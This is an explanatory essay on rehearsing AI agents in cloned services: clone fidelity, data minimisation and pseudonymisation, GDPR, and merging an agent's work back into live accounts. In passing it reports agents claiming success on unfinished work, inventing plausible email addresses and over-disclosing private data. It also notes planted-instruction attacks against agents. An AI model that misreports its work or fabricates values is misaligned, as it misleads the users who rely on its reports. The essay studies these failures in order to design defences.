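A clone can get many details wrong and still be useful for agents to practice on. The most direct evidence comes from Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft, who train agents to operate a web browser. They recorded people using a website and had a coding agent build a clone from the recordings. First versions typically had dead buttons, missing edge cases and inconsistent state changes, and three to five rounds of human feedback fixed most of these problems.

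Researchers built replicas of four websites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) and trained a model on tasks in them. On the live sites, the model completed 83.4% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for a model without the replica training. The gain appeared on all four sites, even though the replicas differed from them in layout, advertising and speed. However, the comparison model had trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so some of the ten-point gain may come from more training of any kind.

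These live tests did not involve a private mailbox or a payment, but the team did build replicas of an email service and a calendar. They filled the email replica with the inbox of an imaginary employee at a small IT firm. An earlier model trained only on public websites completed 16.4% of the email tasks, while a new one trained in the replica completed 77.3%. This shows that an agent can learn the replica, but not whether it would do as well in the freelancer's real mailbox.

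*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) suggests that the quality of the imitation matters too. An agent trained on synthetic websites that had passed checks scored 6.2 to 16.5 percentage points higher on three outside benchmarks than one trained on unchecked sites. The better agent was also trained with a fuller method, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the checks. The benchmarks were themselves controlled environments.

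Some of the remaining gap between imitation and real services comes from ordinary interruptions and delays. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its artificial websites because cleaner ones lack them. An agent that has never had to close a cookie notice may get stuck on the first live page it visits.

### Four ways a clone can mislead

More serious defects mislead the agent or its owner about how the live account will behave. For example, the clone may report that it has saved a change when it hasn't. The freelancer's agent corrects a client's phone number, looks it up again and finds the old one. It might then create a second contact for the same client. If the freelancer responds by telling it to save everything twice, she introduces a fault into her real address book to work around one that exists only in the clone. The drop to 88.7% in *Simulate to Generalize*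 shows that language models are prone to this error. A clone with a proper database should make it less often.

A clone may also be too permissive. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes tests of banking software on moto, a program that imitates Amazon's cloud services but not their delays or rate limits. Suppose the agent sorts all 12,000 messages in a minute in a clone like that. The real mail service might start refusing requests after the first 2,000, and an agent that has never met a refusal could leave the rest unsorted and report that it had finished. A clone with the wrong permissions might also let the agent move a meeting that, in the real calendar, only the client who organised it can change. StrongDM presents the absence of rate limits as an advantage, which it is for testing its own software at high volume, but the owner would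 want the limits switched on for a rehearsal.

Missing history is harder to fix because it is particular to the user. Without source code, Zhang's system got only 9% of scenarios right on a service that relied on existing user accounts, but 100% on a shopping cart whose behaviour was clear from how other programs used it. A new clone of the freelancer's bank would have no past transactions. The agent would pay the invoice without seeing that she had already paid it last week, and it would have no earlier payment to compare with a suspicious new account number. Invented records can fill an empty account, but they won't include last week's payment.

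Finally, the other people in a clone may never answer, or may answer in a way that no real person would. When Awadallah and colleagues tested their agent, it received the same canned reply to every question, telling it to carry on without making things up or taking an irreversible step. This keeps a test moving, but if the freelancer's agent proposes a new meeting time in a clone, it might treat the client's silence as consent. If it did the same on the live account, it could change the calendar before the client replied an hour later with a different time. During training, the same team used a language model to play the user, which gives more varied answers, but not the ones this particular client would give. The agent may also be able to tell from silence or stock replies that the account isn't real.

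### Testing a clone, and keeping it accurate

The basic way to test a clone is to send it and the real service the same requests and compare the replies. Both have to start in the same state, or the clone may fail the test only because it lacks a particular user or event. Wang and colleagues therefore worked out what Lark had contained before each recorded call and loaded that into their imitation first.

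To check an imitation against the real service, Zhang's test program runs a sequence of calls on the real one, saves every reply, resets the imitation and repeats the sequence there. If the first call creates a reservation, later calls to each service use the reservation number that service returned. The program first checks that the status codes and the structure of the replies match, then checks the values. Fixed rules settle most cases. Two language models, neither of which wrote the imitation's replies, judge the doubtful ones, and a person decides when the models disagree.

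Checking values caught errors that checking structure missed. Of 330 runs with source code, 324 had the right structure, but only 304 also had acceptable values. The errors included a wrong expiry time for a payment token and a currency conversion that was off by a fraction of a cent.

Some differences between an imitation and the real service are harmless, since the two will never generate the same message numbers or timestamps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) allows for this in its scoring guide for simulated tools, which covers format, facts, consistency with earlier calls, and the handling of errors and empty results. But ignoring these fields can hide real errors. The banking study masked identifiers and timestamps before comparing two versions of its software, so it would miss any defect confined to them, a limitation noted in the paper. In a calendar, a wrong timestamp could be the only error,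 and masking would hide it.

The freelancer could run tests like these on a spare Gmail account. Testing with her bank is harder, because unless it offers a test version, she can only check how it handles a payment by making a real one.

A clone that passes every test can still become wrong later, because providers add fields, tighten limits and redesign pages. Firefly's recordings return the same responses regardless of what happens to the live servers, which makes experiments repeatable but lets the responses go out of date. *TimeWarp* (2026) studies this kind of change by giving agents several versions of the same websites, because the live web changes too slowly and unpredictably for a controlled study.

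The remedy is to repeat the comparison regularly and update the clone when its replies differ from the real service's. A new version of a client library can give early warning that an API has changed, but it won't reveal every change. If a bank lowers its daily payment limit, the library will work as before, and only a test payment for an amount between the new limit and the old one will expose the difference.

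## Removing, disguising or inventing personal data

In Ang and colleagues' terms, a full copy gives the freelancer state safety but not data safety, since the agent can still read every letter. The copy also makes data safety slightly worse, because her letters now exist in one more place, and perhaps in old snapshots she has forgotten. If the language model runs on another company's servers, whatever the agent reads goes there too.

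An agent can leak personal data without any attacker. *ToolMinimize* (2026) counted how often models put unneeded private details into their tool calls across 20 everyday tasks, with tools such as email, calendars and maps. Even with a prompt about privacy, GPT-4o did this in 36% of its calls and Llama 3.3 70B in 76%. Newer models may do better, but *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents generally understood the risk and still sometimes disclosed sensitive data, for instance when a user pressed them for it. It is more dependable to give the agent only the personal data its task requires, which is called data minimisation. The freelancer can leave out her contacts' data, disguise it or replace it with invented records.

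### Leaving data out

Suppose she wants all 800 phone numbers in the same international format. Her software copies each contact's ID number, phone number and country, and leaves out the names, email addresses, birthdays and notes. The agent reformats the numbers, and the software uses the IDs to put them back in the right contacts. The IDs also have to match those in any other table in the copy. If the software renumbers the contacts but not the invoices, the agent will attribute payments to the wrong clients.

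Which fields to keep depends on the task. To merge duplicate contacts, an agent needs names and email addresses as well as phone numbers, since two people with the same number may just share an office. Making this choice for every job is tedious, and *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates it for agents that read screens. A small model on the user's device scores each button, field and piece of text for how sensitive it is and how necessary it is for the task. MINIM removes what is unnecessary, masks values that are both necessary and sensitive, and sends the rest to the remote agent.

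On 662 test cases built from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, MINIM cut the exposure of irrelevant sensitive text to 10.1% of what the full screen revealed, while keeping 99.3% of the buttons and input fields the tasks needed. Masking sensitive fields worked better than removing them, which kept only 96.5% of the needed buttons and fields and barely reduced exposure further, to 9.9%. The researchers measured what stayed on the screen but didn't test whether an agent could finish the task, which would be impossible if a necessary Send button were missing.

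Leaving out whole records is riskier than leaving out fields. If the freelancer has two clients named Anna Novak and the copy includes only one, the agent has no reason to ask which one the freelancer means. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, with requests such as cancelling a flight reservation under a name that two people shared. When the search tool returned only the first match, 36 older agents went ahead in 79% of runs, about as often as when there really was only one. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in 93–100% of runs.

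Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether there are one or two matches, it will act equally often in both cases before it asks a question. A better model can't solve this. But when the tool returned one record and reported that there were two, the newest models always looked up the second and never acted on a guess. The older agents still guessed in 54% of these runs, and in 20% of runs where the tool listed both records.

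In a simulated shop, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the intended one, and the lookup returned the added customer first. Older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. So if the freelancer's software leaves one Anna Novak out of the copy, it should at least tell the agent that another exists.

### Disguising identifiers

Pseudonyms let the agent work with all the records without learning whom they describe. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of moving contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. The agent writes a program to do the transfer. If the program displays any rows to the agent, the surrounding software first replaces the details with labels such as NAME_1 and EMAIL_1. When the program sends the rows to Salesforce, the software restores the originals, so the real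 details never pass through the model.

Labels like these also hide details the agent may need, such as a phone number's country code. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) therefore replaces each value with a realistic one of the same kind. Suppose the freelancer has a client called Maria Keller. Software on her own computer detects the name and uses a secret key to pick a substitute from a long list, say Laura Brandt. If another client already has that substitute, the software picks again. It stores the real name and its substitute in a table that never leaves her computer.

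Within a session, the key always gives the same result, so Maria appears as Laura Brandt in the contacts, the calendar and the invoices. If she had a different name in each, the agent could not work out what she owed. The next session uses a new key, which makes it harder for the model's provider to connect the two sessions.

The software encrypts Maria's phone number so that the digits change but the length, spacing and country code stay the same. It can shift all the dates in a document by the same number of days, so that a payment due 30 days after an invoice is still due 30 days after it. The software then reverses these changes in the agent's answer.

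This works best for values that the agent moves or compares. If the agent adds a missing digit to an encrypted phone number, decryption will produce an unrelated number. For the formatting job, the freelancer should therefore disguise the names but keep the real phone numbers. Realistic substitutes can also introduce errors that the real data doesn't have. The software picks substitute names and email addresses independently, so Laura Brandt's address may contain someone else's name, and an agent looking for mistakes might "correct" it. An invented name may also belong to a real person, which matters if the agent acts on it outside the copy.

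The main weakness is detection, because the software can't disguise what it doesn't find. In tests on 11,322 sensitive values, Elmahallawy and colleagues detected 97.9% and protected 95.2% of those, which implies that about 7% of all the values stayed exposed. Even a low miss rate is a problem for long documents because they contain many values. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested five existing tools on contracts, letters and medical summaries, 1,000 in UK English and 1,000 in Russian. The best tools left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the English documents and 61% of the Russian ones. The English documents contained about 26 values each, so a tool with an independent 97% chance of hiding each value would still miss at least one in 55% of documents.

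Beskorovainyi's own tool left a whole value visible in only 0.2% of the English documents and 0.3% of the Russian ones. After a language model wrote summaries and replies, the tool restored at least 99% of the English placeholders but only 94.6% of the Russian names, mainly because it got the grammatical endings of surnames wrong. The documents were all artificial and came from the same generator Beskorovainyi had used to develop the tool, so it would probably do worse on the freelancer's mail. Even if a tool detected every name, other details could still identify someone. For example, if a letter describes the only lighthouse museum in the county, a reader could work out who its director is even after the name is changed.

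### Inventing records

Synthetic records can be invented from scratch, like the inbox of Microsoft's imaginary employee, but they may not look much like the freelancer's real account. The alternative is to train a generator on the real records to produce new ones with similar patterns.

For her contacts, a generator might learn how many clients live abroad, how often two of them share a company and how many invoices each receives. It would first invent the contacts, then invent invoices that carry those contacts' IDs. If it produced the two tables separately, some invoices would belong to nobody, and the data would lose patterns such as foreign clients paying later. The results suit a rehearsal copy but not a working copy. (Honeytokens are invented records too.)

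A trained generator may reproduce parts of the real records. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. As Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *SynBench*, state it, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

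D is the address book with Maria Keller in it, and D′ is the same book without her. M is the generator, and S could be every output that includes a client in Maria's village. Under the formula, adding Maria makes such an output at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Generators usually meet the limit by restricting each record's influence during training and adding random noise. Later use of the synthetic data cannot weaken the guarantee.

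The guarantee covers one record, though, and a person can have many. If Maria wrote 300 of the emails, protecting each one separately may not protect her much. Differential privacy doesn't hide general patterns either. If almost all museums pay late, the synthetic data will show this, and a reader can infer that Maria's museum probably does too, even if she was never in the data.

Replacing real data with synthetic data can greatly reduce accuracy, at least for text. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic versions of nine datasets and tested them on real text. One dataset contains sentences from cancer research, which the classifier has to sort by topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, a classifier trained on the real sentences scored 71.7, and one trained on synthetic sentences from a generator without differential privacy scored 48.2. When the same generator used differential privacy,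 with ε between 0.5 and 4, the scores were 10 to 13, hardly better than the 9.1 from always choosing the most common topic.

A diffusion-based generator, which gradually turns noise into text, scored 17 to 18 at the same settings. Another method, EPSVec, did best on this dataset, but no method was best on all nine datasets. These generators used fairly small language models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But quality was worse on text that differed more from the models' training data, and private letters to a freelancer probably differ from it in this way.

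### Finding people in disguised data

*FEST* (2025), a framework for testing synthetic tables, measures three risks from guidelines on European data-protection law. An attacker may single out one person's record, link records that belong to the same person, or use known facts about someone to infer an unknown one. For example, an attacker who knows that a client is a museum director in a certain village might find her record and learn that she pays late.

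Adding noise to real records is weak protection against re-identification. *CVPL* (2026) tried to match protected records to the people they came from. The first guess was right 67.5% of the time for heavily altered records and 0.5% of the time for synthetic ones. The synthetic records were still closer to their sources than chance would explain, which suggests the generator had partly memorised the real records.

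*Neighborhood Watch* (2026) reports a more successful attack on generators that blend each real record with similar ones. Even when the generator blended 100 neighbours, the attack linked 1.07% of records in a medical dataset of about 450 people and 4.06% in a housing dataset of about 20,000 records. Random guessing would succeed only 0.005% of the time on the housing data. If the attack linked the same shares of an address book of 800, it would expose between 9 and 32 people.

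Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, made the broadest comparison, testing fourteen attacks on thirteen ways of protecting a table. The attacker knew a few facts about each person, such as age and postcode, and tried to infer the rest. The choice of protection mattered much more than the choice of attack. Differential privacy helped when ε was below about 10, but raising ε beyond that made little difference. Most correct guesses came from general patterns in the data, not from memorised individuals.

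Tables that kept real records and deleted or swapped some of the values were the most exposed. One method of making such tables left so many columns unchanged that copying the protected table scored 49.3 out of 100 on the researchers' measure of recovered data. The freelancer's reduced copy is a table of this kind. Unlike the tables Golob and colleagues studied, which anyone can download, it would get out only if something went wrong, but she should still treat it as confidential.

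### How agents perform with less data

Minimising the personal data an agent receives is only useful if the agent can still do its job. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSandbox, a design that keeps the user's profile with a permanent agent and starts a temporary agent for each task. A data minimiser selects which details the temporary agent receives. If it withholds a detail, the temporary agent can ask the user to justify releasing it. Other components check incoming and outgoing messages.

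Using GPT-4o on 97 tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, AgentSandbox completed 82.0% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 83.8% for an undefended agent. The drop was larger on the office tasks, which are closest to the freelancer's, from 77.5% to 70.0%. Planted instructions succeeded in 4.3% of attacks, compared with 44.4% for the undefended agent. The experiment tested all the components together, so it doesn't show how much the data minimiser contributed.

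In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what happens when an agent gets less data. Their agents filled in web forms for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical appointments. The forms had optional fields with text that encouraged people to share more. In some runs, the agent received a short summary of what the task required, although it could still open the original documents. The table shows the results for two models on the job application. The over-disclosure score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many kinds of unneeded data the agent submitted with how sensitive they were.

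| What the agent received | Claude Haiku 4.5: success | Claude Haiku 4.5: over-disclosure | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: over-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the documents | 100% | 35.0 | 90% | 23.7 |
| Summary lacking one required email address | 0% | None | 0% | None |
| Complete summary | 100% | Near zero | 100% | Near zero |

When the agents had a complete summary, privacy improved and they succeeded just as often. When one value was missing from the summary, both models made up a plausible email address in every run. The test detected the false addresses, but in the freelancer's contacts an invented address would look like any real one.

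When the missing value was harder to guess, such as an order number, the agents tended to search the other documents and then submit some of what they found. Haiku's over-disclosure score on product returns rose from 0 to 58.1. On travel bookings, however, several models disclosed more with the complete summary. Agents that were told which documents and fields were off limits completed only 30% of tasks and still disclosed unneeded data in 77% of those. A program that checked each form just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering success any further.

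An agent working in a properly reduced copy can't search the other documents for a missing value, but it can still invent one. The freelancer's instructions should therefore give it a way to report the gap. Minimisation may also interfere less with the agent's work as models improve. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more capable models could still perform well with more of the personal details removed from a prompt, though it tested single answers, not agents.

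### Controlling where data goes

Some tasks need the real data. *Data Flow Control* (2026) points out that ordinary database permissions determine who may read or change a record, but not how someone with permission uses it. Data flow control adds rules about which data may contribute to which results.

Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads credit card receipts and adds the deductible ones to a table of business expenses. It needs permission to do both, but it could also put one person's receipts in a report, claim a Porsche that nobody bought or deduct the whole cost of a steak dinner when the law allows half. One rule prevents the last error by allowing a meal into the expenses only if its business share is at most 50%. Another requires every expense to come from a real receipt. Rules can also stop an agent from combining the date on one receipt with the amount on another.

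To apply such rules, the database has to track which input rows produced each output row. Database researchers call this record provenance. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) writes it as a formula, with multiplication for rows that a query joins and addition for results that it merges. If a query joins receipt a with client b and with client c, then merges the two results, the provenance is a×b + a×c. Storing provenance can make queries over 10,000 times slower. The Columbia system instead rewrites each query to check the rules as it runs, and the team measured almost no slowdown on five database engines.

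Asking a language model to check queries is much less reliable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds to judge whether a query broke a simple rule, and scored only 0.4 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms. The test had 13 queries and showed the models only the first 100 results of each. Even a better model could not guarantee correct judgments.

Checking each query separately can miss a leak that comes from combining the answers. Suppose the agent asks for a department's total travel costs, then for the same total without one employee. Each answer is an acceptable group total, but subtracting one from the other reveals what that employee spent. To prevent this, the system would have to track the data through the agent's whole session, including its programs, files and prompts.

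*Environment Steering* (2026) offers a partial solution by checking every action the agent proposes against the rules. If an action breaks a rule, the system can give the agent the reason and let it try again. Some rules depend on meaning, such as whether a message reveals something private. A language model has to judge this and may get it wrong, but the system still uses fixed logic to determine when to check and where the data came from. The freelancer could use such a rule to allow client addresses in her calendar but not in emails to other clients.

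### What the law requires

Data minimisation is a legal duty in the European Union. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but this doesn't cover a freelancer's client records, which are part of her business. She would struggle to justify giving an agent her whole mailbox to reformat phone numbers.

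Pseudonyms reduce the risk, but the GDPR still treats the records as personal data if someone can trace them back to a person with additional information, and the freelancer has the table that links pseudonyms to people. The company running the model may be in a different position. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. Synthetic data falls outside the GDPR only if nobody can reasonably identify a person from it, so the output of a generator that memorises its training records may still be covered.

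The GDPR has no separate rule for tests, but the same court considered them in 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customer records into a test database after a server fault and left them there for about a year and a half, until an ethical hacker got in. The court held that a company may copy customer data for testing if the testing is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, but must not keep the copy for longer than the testing requires. By that reasoning, the freelancer could rehearse a job for her clients on a copy of their real details, but she would have to delete the copy afterwards.

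## Keeping the copy current and merging the work back

The freelancer's agent starts with a copy of her account made at nine. By eleven, a client has emailed a new address, she has corrected two contacts on her phone, and someone has declined a meeting. These changes are only in the live account, so the agent is working from a stale copy.

Updating the copy during the task solves only part of the problem. A model works from its context, the running text of everything it has read and done so far. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CoAgent* (2026) that a value stays in the context as the model first read it. If software updates a client's address in the copy at 10:00, an agent that read the old one at 9:30 will keep using it until it rereads the record or gets a message about the change.

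### How likely a conflict is

Suppose the agent's work depends on k records, and each one changes in the live account λ times an hour on average. If changes come at random moments and at a steady rate, the chance that one record stays the same for T hours is exp(−λT). If the records also change independently of one another, the chance that all of them stay the same is the product of k such terms, or exp(−λkT). Counting any change to one of these records as a conflict, the chance of at least one is

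P = 1 − exp(−λkT)

If a two-hour task depends on 50 records that each change once every 200 hours, λkT is 50 × 2 / 200 = 0.5, and the chance of a conflict is about 39%. For a fifteen-minute task, the chance is about 6%. The k records include those the agent only reads, and Lyu and colleagues note that agents read widely. If the two-hour task depended on all 800 contacts, λkT would be 8 and a conflict would be almost certain.

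The independence assumption is often wrong. When a client moves office, its address, phone number and billing details change together. If the 50 records changed in ten groups of five, the two-hour risk would fall from 39% to about 10%, but each conflict would affect five records. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because the freelancer probably gives the agent work on clients she is dealing with that week, and their records change more often than average. The formula is therefore better for comparing options than for predicting how many conflicts she will get.

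### Shorter tasks, refreshes and live notices

The simplest remedy is to split the job. If eight fifteen-minute tasks each used all 50 records, the chance of a conflict somewhere would still be 39%, but a conflict would spoil fifteen minutes of work instead of two hours. If each task used only its own share of the records, the chance for the whole job would fall to 6%. Splitting the job this way requires eight copies and eight merges. Copies take few resources to make, but some jobs are hard to split. For example, an agent looking for duplicate contacts has to compare each one with all the others.

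Another option is to refresh the copy at intervals. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* studied how to do this for a source that changes on its own. Using data collected from 270 websites over more than four months, it found that its refresh policy kept a copy much fresher than the policies then in use. An agent's working copy is harder to refresh because it also contains the agent's changes, so each refresh has to merge in the new data without overwriting them. Even after a refresh, the agent still has the old values in its context.

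A continuous feed of changes can also keep an agent's context current. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, which notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read. The agent then judges whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value. They tested this on ten pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks that they had designed to interfere with each other. The pairs finished 1.4 times faster than when the agents worked one after the other, and used 15% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). In 5 of 100 trials, an agent misjudged a notice and the result was wrong. The agents ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model, so stronger models may do better.

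Sending every notice to everyone can create an endless loop. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. Each correction triggers a notice that makes the other agent correct its own value. CoAgent avoids this by ranking the agents in advance and sending notices only from higher-ranked agents to lower-ranked ones. It would make sense to rank the freelancer's changes first and have the agent adjust to them.

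CoAgent's agents worked on live systems, so its results only suggest how notices would work with a copy. The feed also works only if the service reports its changes promptly. If the feed includes new mail, it can bring in a message with planted instructions during the task.

### Checking at the end

Databases often prevent conflicts with locks, which stop anyone else from changing a record until the work is finished. A lock would stop the freelancer from changing her own contacts for two hours. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) proposed an alternative for cases where conflicts are rare.

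The method has three phases. In the read phase, a transaction (a group of operations that belong together) reads freely but changes only private copies. In the validation phase, the system compares the list of what the transaction read with the lists of what others wrote in the meantime. If the lists have no items in common, the write phase makes the private copies public. Otherwise, the system discards the work and restarts the transaction.

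An agent in a working copy is already in something like the read phase, but it may have to restart a long task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability exp(−λkT), the job takes exp(λkT) attempts on average. That is 1.06 attempts for the fifteen-minute task and 1.65 for the two-hour one. If the two-hour task involves all 800 contacts, the average is nearly 3,000, so the agent would effectively never finish. Kung and Robinson's fallback for a transaction that keeps failing was to run it once more with everyone else locked out of the whole database. They assumed that very long read phases would be rare, but long tasks are normal for agents.

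Lyu and colleagues compared both methods with CoAgent on the same ten pairs of tasks. Optimistic checking caused 0.95 restarts per trial and took 83% more tokens and slightly more time than running the agents one at a time. Locking was only 4% faster than running them one at a time, because the agents often ended up waiting for each other's locks and one had to start over. The tasks were built to conflict, so the results measure the delay and extra tokens when conflicts occur but not how often they occur.

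*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) recommends locking when wasted model work outweighs the lost chance to collaborate. That makes sense when several agents are working overnight, but less so when an owner is using their mailbox.

The same paper describes a gap in systems that validate only write operations. In three test runs, one agent read a support ticket and passed it on while another agent was updating it. Because the first agent had changed nothing, the system did not detect that the agent had passed on an old version. Kung and Robinson had avoided this problem by treating the answer to a query as a write, so the system had to validate it too. If the freelancer asks for a list of unpaid invoices, her software should check that the list is still correct when the agent delivers it.

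### Which changes should block the work

The easiest way to check whether a record has changed is to compare version numbers. Google's *Method* page on updating a contact describes a similar check, in which each contact has an etag, a label that changes whenever the contact does. If an update carries an outdated etag, the service rejects the update, and the software should fetch the latest contact and merge its changes into that.

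But a new version doesn't always matter. If the agent has reformatted Maria Keller's phone number and the freelancer has added a birthday, both changes can stand. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. Just before each operation took effect, they made another change that was either harmful or harmless to it.

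With no effective check, 45.5% of all operations did something unsafe. Comparing version numbers prevented every unsafe write but also blocked 80% of the operations where the other change was harmless. Checking only the facts that made the operation safe, such as whether an approval was still valid, prevented the same unsafe writes and blocked none of the harmless cases. The 80% depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so it would differ in a real account.

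The precise check covers only the facts on its list. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that were not on the list, such as an approval that expired while the agent was working, and the check missed all five. The version check caught the three in which the record itself had changed. For the phone numbers, the freelancer's software could use the precise check and require only that the number is still the one the agent read. The version check is safer for a deletion, because she may not think of every relevant fact.

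The surrounding software should also record the version number rather than rely on the model to supply it. When the software used the number from the model's request, 4.9% of operations were unsafe, compared with none when it used its own record. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its requests.

The message an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it repeats an unsafe action. Four small models tried the same unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases when the message reported only that the version had changed and came with a reading that might be out of date. They did so in 5.2% of cases when the message reported that a condition had failed and showed the current data. Naming the condition reduced the rate to 1.6%.

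### Merging one contact

Comparing the copy with the live account shows where they differ but not who made the change. A three-way merge also uses the base, the record as it was when the copy was made. Here is Maria Keller's contact after the freelancer and the agent both edited it over two hours.

| Field | Base, at nine | Live account | Agent's copy | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 07700 900123 | 07700 900123 | +44 7700 900123 | +44 7700 900123 |
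| Job | Curator | Director | Curator | Director |
| Employer | Lighthous Museum | Lighthouse Museum | Lighthouse Museum | Lighthouse Museum |
| Street | 12 Harbour Road | 14 Harbour Road | 21 Harbour Road | Conflict |

The merge keeps the agent's new phone number and the freelancer's new job title because nobody else changed those fields. Both made the same correction to the employer, so there is nothing to resolve. They changed the street in different ways, so somebody has to choose between the two versions.

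The base matters most for deletions. If a contact is in the live account but not in the copy, either the agent deleted it or the freelancer added it after nine, and only the base shows which. So her software must keep the nine o'clock snapshot until the merge is finished.

Some changes can avoid conflicts. *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution*, by Gray, Helland and colleagues, describes a system in which disconnected devices propose changes and later apply them to a master copy, much as a working copy does. The paper recommends changes that give the same result in any order. If the agent's software records "add the label Museum" rather than "set the labels to Client, Museum", it can apply the change even if the freelancer has added another label in the meantime.

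### Git4Data and Aegis OS

Git4Data, the database Gou and colleagues built, performs three-way merges on whole tables, reading only the data that changed after the branch was created. Merging 1,000 changed rows into a 100-gigabyte table took 0.35 seconds, compared with 322 seconds for equivalent hand-written database commands.

It compares whole rows, however, not separate fields. If Maria's contact is one row, the new phone number and the new job title conflict even though they are in different columns. The user chooses one of three policies for such cases:

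- FAIL stops the merge, so none of the agent's changes reach the live table.
- SKIP keeps the live row, so Maria is a director but her phone number is still in the old format.
- ACCEPT keeps the agent's row, so the phone number is right but Maria is a curator again.

FAIL is the safest default for the freelancer, but a conflict in one contact would block the other 799. SKIP suits a tidying job better, since she loses only some formatting and the agent can redo those rows from a new copy. ACCEPT can undo her own work without warning, so she should use it only after looking at the differences.

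*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that adds a test before applying an agent's work. When an agent asks to apply its work, the system first merges recent changes from the live project into the agent's copy. It can then run a test command there, such as compiling the program. It also compares the base, live and agent's versions of each file line by line. If the test fails or two edits conflict, the system applies nothing and reports the problem to the agent.

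Zhao had three agents edit the same file. All three sets of changes survived, whereas only the last one did when the agents wrote directly to a shared file. In another experiment, two agents changed the same line differently, and Aegis OS caught the conflict in all ten trials. In a third, one agent renamed a function while another added a call to it under the old name, on a different line. The edits merged cleanly as text, but the program no longer compiled, and the test caught this in all ten trials. Each set of ten trials repeated one simple scenario, so the results show that the mechanism works but don't measure how many real conflicts it would catch.

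The freelancer's software could run similar tests on the merged copy, such as checking that every invoice belongs to an existing contact and that no two meetings overlap. But she might change something while they run. *AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a system for long agent tasks, handles this by tying each result to the version it was based on. If that version is out of date, the system must rebuild the result on the current one and repeat every check. It saves the result only if nothing has changed again by then.

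A merge can also carry a harmful change out of the copy. Some files in a code project, such as build scripts, run automatically. Aegis OS always requires a person's approval before applying changes to these files, even if the user has approved the agent's other changes for the next hour. The equivalent in a mailbox would be a rule that forwards incoming mail, which does nothing in the copy but takes effect as soon as it reaches the live account.

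### Clean merges that are wrong

Suppose the freelancer's Thursday afternoon is free when the agent's calendar is copied at 9:00. At 10:00 she books a client call for 14:00 to 15:00. The agent, still working from the 9:00 copy, moves another client's meeting to 14:30. The merge keeps both changes because they affect different events. She is now double-booked, even though neither calendar had overlapping meetings before the merge.

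Checking that what the agent read is still true may not catch this either. The new call wasn't in the copy, so it isn't among the records the agent read. To catch the new call, the software would have to save the agent's search ("everything on Thursday afternoon") and rerun it before the merge.

Gou and colleagues acknowledge that changes to separate rows can break a rule that neither branch breaks alone, and leave the problem open. Lyu and colleagues recorded a real case on a cluster of servers. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software version. Another was creating a trial copy of one of those services, and it read the version number just before the repair. The first agent had listed the services before the trial copy existed, so it didn't repair the copy. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version. The agents had never changed the same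 object, and the error would not have occurred if either one had finished before the other started. With CoAgent, the second agent received a notice of the repair and corrected the version with a single command.

A system can enforce a rule known in advance by checking it at the moment of writing and blocking other changes until the write is complete. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a file that an agent may delete only if nothing refers to it. When they checked for references in the same command as the deletion, the check missed a reference that was being added at that moment in all 100 trials. When the deletion and the addition of a reference both had to take the same lock first, no unsafe deletion occurred, and the delay was about 0.2 milliseconds.

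A lock that lasts milliseconds would not bother the freelancer, unlike one that lasts two hours. But the lock works only if every program that writes to the calendar uses it, including the app on her phone. With an outside calendar service, her software may only be able to check again for overlaps right after the merge and tell her about any it finds.

### How often agents' work conflicts

The best data comes from programming, where agents submit their work as pull requests, proposals to merge changes into a project. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examines 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 projects. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project.

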